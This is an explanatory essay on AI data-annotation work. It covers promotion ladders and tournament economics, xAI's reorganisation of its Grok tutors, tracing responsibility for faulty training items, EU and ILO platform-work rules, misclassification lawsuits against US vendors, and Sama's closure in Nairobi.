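A vendor can also reward excellent writers without asking them to review. Two jobs on the ladder that Kittur and colleagues proposed would suit the better writer here: writing gold tasks, and testing new tasks for unclear instructions before other workers have to follow them.

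### Promotion as a prize

Economists have studied promotion as a contest. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed workers whose pay depends on their rank rather than on how much they produce. They showed that prizes for rank can motivate workers as efficiently as payment for output if the workers don't mind risk.

This could suit annotation, because a vendor often can't measure how good a memo is but can find someone to judge which of two memos is better. Ranking also removes some kinds of bad luck. If a batch of tax questions is unusually hard, all the accountants make more mistakes, but their ranking needn't change.

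In the simplest version of the theory, two equally able people compete for one post. Each works harder until

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g

Here C′(e) is the cost to the worker of a little more effort, W₁ is the winner's pay, W₂ is the loser's pay, and g is how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. A bigger difference in pay makes workers try harder. If promotions depend largely on luck, as they would if ratings only weakly followed accuracy, g is small and the vendor must offer a larger prize to get the same effort.

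The value of a promotion also depends on how long the job lasts. At GlobalLogic, super raters earned $4.38 an hour more on average than generalists who hadn't been promoted. That adds up to $8,760 over 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, but only about $350 over a two-week project. If a rater could raise her chance of promotion by five percentage points by studying the guidelines for ten unpaid hours, her expected gain in pay would be $438 for the year-long job and about $18 for the two-week one. Ten hours of paid work at the generalist rate of $17.47 would earn her about $175, so studying would be worthwhile only for the longer job.

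Most of the people who answered the union's question on promotion at GlobalLogic had received no raise for it, so even $8,760 overstates the usual financial gain there. Promotion may still have brought them more interesting work or better protection from dismissal.

Lazear and Rosen also found that, when workers differ in ability, less able workers try to join firms meant for more able ones. A vendor known for generous promotions would therefore attract applicants who are unlikely to be promoted, so an entrance exam would be more useful.

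### What happened when firms promoted their best sellers

Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a data project when it promotes its best annotators. The closest large study, *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019), concerns salespeople. It used records from 131 American firms to test the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. The records covered 38,843 workers, of whom the firms promoted 1,553, or 4%, to management, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019).

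When choosing managers, the firms gave a lot of weight to sales and too little to characteristics that better predicted success in the job. Benson and colleagues estimate that this was expensive. It may have been a mistake, or the firms may have accepted worse managers because the hope of promotion made everyone sell more. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but some firms behaved as if they understood the trade-off. They gave less weight to sales when managers had more responsibility and when salespeople already earned strong rewards for their results.

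A sales manager stops selling and starts leading people, which resembles the move from annotator to team leader. A reviewer still works on the same kind of item as an annotator, so an annotator's past accuracy should predict reviewing ability better than sales predict management ability. The risk of promoting the wrong person is therefore probably greater for team leaders than for reviewers.

Firms also know exactly how much each person sells, while vendors often have only a reviewer's opinion of a long memo. If the reviewer's score depends partly on luck, a vendor that promotes the highest scorer will sometimes choose someone who isn't even the best annotator. This adds to the problem in the sales study.

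Firms that paid well for sales didn't have to reward selling with promotion, and this is one result that seems likely to carry over to annotation vendors. A vendor that pays annotators an accuracy bonus, as CHAI did, can choose its reviewers for their judgement without leaving good annotators unrewarded. A vendor that pays everyone the same hourly rate has little to offer good annotators except promotion, so it has a stronger reason to promote the best ones even if they make mediocre reviewers.

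### Ladders that exist

Open platforms often have only two levels of worker. Mechanical Turk gave some workers the title "Master", and individual customers kept private lists of people they trusted. Workers on these lists had access to more tasks but no authority over anyone.

Projects with reviewers, such as Argonaut and CHAI, have more steps, and the higher ones bring authority over other people's work.

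The best-paid leadership posts may not be filled by promoting annotators. SuperAnnotate advertised its Swedish leader's job publicly, at up to $60 an hour, and Mercor looks outside data work for its project leads. An annotator with the right background could apply for either job, but neither requires having worked as an annotator at the company.

China's national occupational standard for AI trainers sets five grades, from junior worker to senior technician, which no single vendor controls. A national grade comes closer than a vendor's job title to the transferable credentials that Kittur and colleagues wanted, because a new employer can recognise it without seeing any confidential work. A high grade shows that an annotator is qualified, but they still need a vendor that has a reviewer's post to fill and is willing to pay more for it.

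American data workers describe a much less orderly promotion process. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed 15 of them for a survey that ran from April to July 2025. Many wanted to advance, and some had been promoted, but most said it wasn't clear how to progress in their companies. A worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, said "It felt like a dead end" and complained that nobody explained how to earn a higher rate.

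One worker with a PhD reported quickly being offered a promotion that would have added more work than pay. The same worker said that the company promised raises to many people who then became the first to lose their jobs. It's unclear from one account how common this is, but if it happens often, workers have a reason to avoid promotion, because a raise makes them more expensive and so more likely to be dismissed.

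The survey also suggests why outside credentials matter. Confidentiality agreements prevented workers from describing their jobs in detail to other employers. One worker had free access to LinkedIn online courses until the company withdrew it from contract staff. Supervisors then told those workers off for studying during quiet periods, while leads could still use the time for professional development. The workers therefore had less chance to learn the skills they needed to become leads.

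Workers had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had been there for more than three years. They were still in those jobs when they answered, so their total time there will be longer. But a promotion system with several levels works best when workers stay long enough to move up through it, as many of Argonaut's workers did.

Full-time employees had a median wage of $21.00 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. This $6.40 gap is larger than the average gap between generalists and super raters at GlobalLogic, so a part-time worker might gain more from full-time hours than from a better title. But these figures compare different people at different companies, so a worker who moved to a full-time contract wouldn't necessarily gain the full $6.40.

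About four fifths of those surveyed were already employees, the top step of the career ladder that Kittur and colleagues proposed in 2013, but employment had evidently not given them the career the proposal was meant to create. The unions and campaigners who ran the survey recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted dissatisfied workers, and they did not report what percentage saw their jobs as dead ends. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

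### xAI and the move to specialists

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reorganised the people who train its chatbot, Grok. The case is useful because xAI directly hired many of its annotators, whom it calls AI tutors. Its rivals typically rely on contractors from other firms, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). xAI has said little publicly, so most of what is known comes from workers and internal messages.

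At least nine of the about a dozen managers who oversaw xAI's tutors lost access to the company's Slack over one weekend, according to Briefly's *Leadership changes hit the xAI team training Grok*. The new head, Diego Pasini, then told staff to take tests that would decide their future roles. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that the tests were for supervisors as well as generalist tutors.

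Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that workers had less than 24 hours to complete the tests, and that two stayed up all night. Subjects included science, coding and safety. A test for "Shitposters and Doomscrollers" asked people to rate posts on Musk's social network X from "Weak" to "Banger" and to send a screenshot of their own activity there. An audio test asked them to distinguish a human voice from an AI-generated one.

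On 12 September, the day the tests were due, xAI dismissed at least 500 of about 1,500 people on the team, most of them generalists. Three days later, Pasini told the remaining staff that there would be no more cuts and that they would get a 10% raise. Within hours, more than a hundred people lost their jobs. Many of them seem to have worked on international contracts through outside agencies.

At the same time, xAI announced it would expand its specialist team tenfold. It advertised the new jobs at $45–100 an hour, up from $35–65 for earlier annotator jobs. The company assigned the remaining generalists to specialties ranging from finance and science to memes and safety.

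The tests could reveal knowledge that a tutor's past record didn't show. Someone who had spent months labelling audio might know a lot of chemistry, for example. But a short subject test can't show whether a person works carefully for months or trains colleagues well, so it leaves out most of a supervisor's job. Business Insider doesn't report how xAI used the scores, and the company had very little time to mark the tests because the dismissals began on the day of the deadline.

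The new arrangement was also unstable. In March 2026, xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance*, 2026). That month it also laid off more people, both on and outside the training team. By early June it had paused hiring specialists. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the personnel department couldn't keep up with applications and that the pause was meant to be temporary. The leaders responsible for finance and for medicine, law and science had also left.

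Days later, Jack Garabedian replaced Pasini. He had been an engineer at SpaceX since 2021 and came from its satellite-internet service, Starlink, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). SpaceX and xAI had merged earlier in the year, so the appointment was internal to the group, but Garabedian had not risen through the team he was chosen to lead.

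### Does hiring experts close the route upward?

The xAI case seems to support the idea that hiring experts directly ends promotion from below. The company dismissed hundreds of generalists and most of their managers, then offered higher pay to people from outside. The supervisor jobs that some tutors may have been working towards disappeared within a week or two.

But xAI changed too many things at once for anyone to show that hiring experts was the cause. It could have recruited bankers and still promoted its best tutors. The remaining generalists also moved into specialties, some of which, such as audio or memes, don't require a professional qualification. Tutors who kept their jobs may have been able to earn more this way without being promoted, although the reports don't include how many people received the new rates.

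Other projects have had a separate promotion path for experts. *GDPval* and CHAI both recruited outside professionals and then promoted some of them to reviewer.

These examples concern people who already had the relevant knowledge. A generalist who does excellent work for a year still can't review a diagnosis as a physician would. So when a vendor moves from simple labels to medical or legal work, generalists tend not to qualify for the reviewer posts, even if the vendor wants to promote them.

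Some jobs still depend less on subject knowledge, such as the first human check in *GDPval*, which generalists carried out. A generalist could also learn to run onboarding, keep the log of difficult cases, or find instructions that people misunderstand. A vendor that wanted to keep promotion open to its annotators could advertise these jobs to them first and test candidates on the work itself. It would also have to pay more for these jobs, or people would turn them down, as some at GlobalLogic did.

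## Who is accountable for the data and for the workers

Promoting someone to reviewer or team leader gives them power over other people's work, but it doesn't determine who is accountable when that work goes wrong. Different people may be responsible when faulty data misleads a model's users and when bad management harms the workers who make the data. For example, an accountant who leaves a deadline out of a memo may be at fault for the memo and still have a good claim for unpaid wages.

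### Tracing one bad item

Suppose an AI developer notices that its model never warns home sellers about the five-year rule. In the training data, the developer finds the memo for Anna, which omits the August 2027 deadline and has the accountant's name on it. The accountant may not be responsible for the omission, even though she appears to be. She may have included the deadline, and the reviewer may have cut it because the team leader had told everyone to keep memos to one page. The team leader may have given that instruction because the vendor's project lead had heard that the client liked short answers.

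To find out, the developer needs to know who wrote the memo, what each person changed afterwards, who approved it and which version of the guidelines applied that day. It also needs the team leader's rulings. If the vendor began to require deadlines on 1 March, a memo written on 20 February without one followed the guidelines in force then.

| What the records show | Who could have prevented the mistake |
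|---|---|
| The accountant never mentioned the deadline, and the guidelines required it | The accountant, and the reviewer who accepted the memo |
| The accountant mentioned it and the reviewer deleted it | The reviewer |
| The reviewer deleted it because of a ruling on length | The team leader |
| The guidelines told everyone to leave deadlines out | Whoever wrote or approved the guidelines |
| The approved memo had the deadline, but the developer's copy doesn't | The vendor's or the developer's engineers |

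The simplest way to lose track of who made an error is to let a correction overwrite the original. In the earlier model, the better reviewer left 58 wrong memos in every 1,000, and 18 of those (31%) were right until the reviewer changed them. If the vendor keeps only the final version under the author's name, the accountants who wrote the memos get the blame for all 58. A full log of changes, like LILT's, would show who introduced each error.

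Hiding account holders' names from reviewers prevents favouritism, and it does no harm as long as the vendor can link each account to a person. That link fails when someone lends or sells an account, so vendors have a reason to check identities.

In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over its Outlier platform. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. A research group called DiPLab found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, and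 noyb says the platform repeats these checks without explanation.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. A week later, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that regulators had not found any wrongdoing. A keystroke record could help show that someone pasted in a chatbot's answer. It is much less useful for Anna's memo, because it would include the reviewer's deletion of a sentence but not the team leader's request for shorter memos. A one-line reason next to each change would explain the edits better and be less intrusive.

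Subcontracting splits the record of each item's history among several companies, and no single vendor can reassemble it. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io mapped how data flows out of 39 African countries. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it goes first to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Each company in such a chain may know only its direct customer, and if one closes, its part of the history may disappear. A developer can avoid this by requiring vendors to deliver each item's history with the item, using account numbers instead of names to protect the workers' privacy.

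### Whether more tiers make responsibility clearer

The argument for tiers is that each layer adds a decision by a named person. A vendor with an annotator, a reviewer and an auditor can find out which of them saw the memo and what each did. It can also tell whether a mistake is typical. If the auditor's random samples show that one reviewer misses deadlines every week, the vendor can retrain that reviewer.

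The argument against is that people take less care when they know someone else will check. Suppose a single reviewer, who knows that nobody will look at the memo again, catches 80% of mistakes and misses 20%. Two reviewers who each miss a share 1 − c, independently of each other, together miss

(1 − c)²

If two reviewers are each as careful as the single reviewer, together they miss only 4% of errors. If each relaxes and catches only 60%, together they miss 16%, so the vendor has doubled its review costs to reduce missed errors from 20% to 16%. If each catches less than about 55%, the two miss more than one careful reviewer would. With three reviewers, that threshold is about 42%.

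Blame also becomes harder to assign when three people have approved the same memo, because each can say that the other two should have noticed the error. The vendor may find it easiest to penalise the accountant.

Both effects depend on whether the tiers check the same things. A vendor can give each reviewer a different job, as *GDPval* did. If one reviewer checks the tax law and another checks the arithmetic, the first is clearly responsible for an omitted deadline, but nobody catches what that reviewer misses. A vendor that wants two people to check the law can still keep responsibility clear by having them decide separately and recording both decisions.

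None of this holds the developers at the top of the chain accountable. The developer decides how much to pay, how quickly it wants the data and whether annotators may know what it is for. A developer that allows 15 minutes for a review that needs an hour could prevent the resulting mistakes more easily than any reviewer could. Developers can reply that they hire vendors because they lack the expertise to run such projects, and that a vendor can refuse an impossible deadline. That reply is weaker when the vendor depends on one customer.

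### What EU law requires of the developer

Under the EU AI Act, the legal duty falls on the company that puts an AI system on the market, whoever labelled the data. The Act's strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 10 requires suitable practices for preparing the data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its purpose. The company must also describe the labelling procedures in the system's technical documentation.

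These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act doesn't require a record of who approved each label, so a company could describe its labelling procedure accurately and still be unable to say who removed the deadline from Anna's memo. A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so Article 10 doesn't cover most of the memos, rubrics and comparisons that experts write for chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models have separate, looser duties, including documenting where their training data came from and how they selected it.

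### What developers disclose about annotators

AI companies' voluntary disclosures about data workers were once fairly detailed. OpenAI reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors had written and ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and published a survey of their ages, nationalities and education. Later disclosures are often vaguer. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions, but didn't give the number of workers or their wages.

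Developers are more open about the people who write tests than about the people who produce training data. OpenAI published the average experience of its *GDPval* experts and the number of physicians who worked on *HealthBench*, presumably because good credentials make a test more convincing. Nobody outside the company can inspect training data, so developers gain less by describing who made it.

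Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters figure of more than 900,000 freelancers on Outlier. Vendor totals like this don't show how many freelancers worked for a particular developer or who checked what they wrote.

### When supervision is evidence of employment

Working out who is accountable for the workers usually starts with whether they are employees. Employees have a right to a minimum wage and, in many countries, to overtime pay and sick leave, which independent contractors generally lack. Some of the Mercor annotators Dzieza met earned $16 an hour. California's minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90, so a vendor there could legally pay $16 to a contractor but not to an employee.

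Courts look at how people actually work, whatever the contract calls them. A homeowner who hires a painter can reject a badly painted wall, but normally leaves the painter to decide how and when to paint it. A company that controls how and when people work looks more like an employer.

Annotation vendors judge results and also exert some control over how people work. Rejecting a memo that leaves out a deadline is a judgement about the result, which any customer may make. Compulsory training, target times and screen-monitoring software control how people work. Set hours are also strong evidence of employment, because a contractor can normally choose when to work and whether to take other clients. Quality scores could support either side. Using a score to decide whether to accept an item is an ordinary check, but using one to decide how many hours someone may work next week, as in Argonaut,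 resembles a manager's appraisal.

In California, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor generally has to prove that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition is difficult to prove for a company that sells labelled data. It can argue that its business is running a marketplace for clients and experts, but that is hard to reconcile with its writing the guidelines and checking the answers.

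The law exempts some licensed professionals, including doctors, lawyers and accountants, from this test under certain conditions. For those professionals, courts instead weigh a longer list of factors, of which control is the most important. An accountant who writes tax memos might therefore count as a contractor, while a generalist who worked the same hours would not.

Vendors that use contractors face a conflict between good data and low labour costs. Calibration, frequent feedback and close supervision can make annotators more accurate, but are also evidence that the annotators are employees. A vendor that wants to keep them as contractors therefore has a reason to train them less or to present instructions as optional, while one that employs them can supervise them as closely as it likes.

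### The suits against American vendors

Annotators have sued Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor in the United States, alleging that the companies misclassified employees as contractors. Former Scale workers filed two cases in California, in December 2024 and January 2025. They said they had lost wages because Scale called them contractors and didn't pay them for all the time they worked. Scale replied that it complied with the law and would defend itself. The federal Department of Labor also investigated Scale's pay practices but dropped the investigation in May 2025.

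The case against Surge followed the same month and concerned people who worked through its platforms, including DataAnnotation. Contractors have made the same kind of claim against Mercor. These are all allegations. A ruling on one vendor needn't apply to the others, because they control their workers to different degrees. Mercor requires monitoring software, for instance, while another vendor might only check finished items.

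The dispute over Google's raters is different because it is about which company employs them. Nobody denies that many of them are employees. GlobalLogic and its staffing firms hire and pay the raters, and Google uses their ratings. After GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people in 2025, two raters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. They said they had lost their jobs for speaking up about pay and conditions. Google replied that the raters work for GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, and that those companies are responsible for their working conditions.

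The raters' side would need to show that Google is a joint employer, meaning that it shares control over their jobs. In 2024 a federal court struck down a rule that would have counted indirect control, leaving in place an older rule that requires direct and immediate control. The older rule favours a client at the top of a tiered project. If Google writes the guidelines and a GlobalLogic team leader enforces them, most of Google's influence on the raters is indirect.

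### The team leader who is also a contractor

Accountability for the data and for the workers is harder to assign when a contractor leads the team. SuperAnnotate's Swedish leader, for example, trains people, checks their work and messages those who have stopped working. If a vendor chose the leader, wrote the list of duties and pays for the hours, the leader is exercising the vendor's control on its behalf. The vendor would then have a weak argument that it doesn't supervise its annotators because another contractor does.

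The same facts suggest that the leader may also be an employee. Scheduled calls, assigned duties and an hourly rate leave the leader little independence. A leader who recruited annotators, agreed on their pay and delivered finished data to the vendor for a fixed price would instead be running a small business, and might be the annotators' employer.

A team leader on contract who gives a bad ruling causes faulty data, but may have had no way to ask the client what it wanted and no paid time to write the ruling down. The vendor could have provided both. It can reasonably hold leaders responsible for failing to record a decision or pass on a question, but hardly for guessing wrong when they had no choice but to guess.

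### The EU Platform Work Directive

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, the law presumes that a person is an employee if the facts indicate control and direction, and the burden of proving otherwise shifts to the platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*. An annotator who can show messages from a team leader and a log of target times would therefore start with an advantage in a dispute over employment status.

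The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone, as Mondaq explains. Suppose a reviewer returns six of an accountant's memos, her quality score falls, and the vendor's software locks her account. According to Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, she can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and then for a review.

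This protects her only if the person who decides looks at the evidence. A manager who confirms every suspension the software recommends without checking the evidence meets the requirement only formally. To review a suspension properly, the manager needs her original memos, the reviewer's changes and the guidelines that applied at the time. A developer needs the same records to trace a faulty item, so a vendor that keeps them can answer questions about both the item and the suspension.

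The directive also restricts monitoring. Mondaq reports that platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state, private conversations or biometric identification, or collect data while they are not working. The rule against collecting data outside work could affect keystroke tracking if the tracker keeps running during a break. The ban on biometric identification may not cover Outlier's identity checks, because comparing a worker's face with her passport is different from searching for that face in a database.

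Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Germany was still drafting its legislation in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), and was considering whether to make platforms employ workers directly instead of using subcontractors. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary had taken no steps at the time of writing. Delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law contains it.

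### The new international convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The treaty covers online data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which also reports that the United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. The overall vote was 406 to 8 in favour, with 36 abstentions. The ILO had also planned a more detailed, non-binding recommendation to go with the treaty, but delegates ran out of time.

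The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is weaker than the EU directive on the points that matter most for annotators.

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Presumed if facts show control; the platform must disprove it | States must ensure correct classification, based mainly on the facts |
| Suspending a worker | A human must decide | Software may decide, but the worker can ask for a review |
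| Decisions a worker can question | Those that software takes or supports | Those that software generates |
| Start | National law due by 2 December 2026 | Twelve months after two states ratify |

If a team leader removes the accountant from the project after reading a low score, the accountant could ask for an explanation under the directive, because software supported the decision. She might not get one under the convention, because a person made the decision. The right to a review also applies only "as appropriate", which gives governments considerable discretion.

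The convention cannot take effect before June 2027, and it will bind only the states that ratify it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre points out that the convention leaves disputes about pay and employment status unsettled, and that workers could lose protection because of how a country classifies them. But a state that ratifies must apply the rules to everyone who does platform work in its territory, so by ratifying, Kenya could protect annotators in Nairobi who work for an American platform.

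Both texts were written with software-run platforms in mind. The convention applies to companies that organise work "using automated decision-making systems". An outsourcing firm whose human team leaders hand out all the tasks may fall outside it, though its staff are more likely to be ordinary employees. The convention requires governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, such as subcontractors that supply workers. It assigns none to clients, so an AI developer that buys from a platform has no duties of its own under the convention.

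### How Sama closed

Sama employed its annotators and moderators in Nairobi, so most of the argument there has been over the unsettled question of whether Meta, its largest customer, is also responsible for them. The moderators removed violent and illegal posts from Facebook and did not label training data, but they worked for the same vendor as the annotators, under a similar contract.

Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, traces Meta's relationship with Sama to 2017, when Meta hired the company to label data and about 1,500 staff worked on it. In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, who had led an attempt to unionise its moderators. Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

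Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022. The next year, about 200 former moderators, whose work had included watching videos of murder and child abuse, sued over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support. They are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8 million each. Sama replied that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Meta said it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a separate suit in which 30 people are seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings each.

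Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a company based elsewhere, and that Meta had never employed the moderators. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The ruling did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything, and the $1.6 billion case was still going on three years later.

Sama stopped moderating content in January 2023, cutting about 200 jobs, but continued to label data for Meta. In February 2026, Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's annotators had seen intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta ended the contract less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the annotators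 lost their work because some of them had talked to journalists, but it doesn't prove that they did. In April, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies.

Time (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was liquidating and had cited lawsuits as the reason. A claim for $1.6 billion would frighten most lenders, even if the moderators were likely to win only a fraction of it. But Sama had also just lost a contract that supported more than a thousand jobs, and a closing company has reasons to emphasise causes outside its control. The lawsuits and the lost contract probably reinforced each other, since a vendor with plenty of other customers could have paid its lawyers for longer.

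Some people conclude that suing vendors destroys jobs, and many of those who got the jobs did benefit from them. Vota describes a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who received only the training gained nothing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 35 tech workers petitioned a Kenyan court to stop a bill. According to the workers, the country's president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also accused the Senate of favouring technology companies over workers.

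Protecting vendors from lawsuits might keep some of them open, but it would leave injured workers without a remedy unless the client took responsibility. Making clients liable together with their vendors would give Meta a reason to check conditions in Nairobi before anyone sued. But it might also lead clients to move the work to countries with weaker rules, or to avoid supervising vendors closely in case a court treated supervision as control.

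The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that supports the petitioners, has called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports its argument that workers now have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefited from their work stands back. The liquidation makes this problem more urgent because, if the moderators win and Sama's remaining assets don't cover the award, they can collect the rest only from Meta, and only if the court finds that Meta was also responsible for them.
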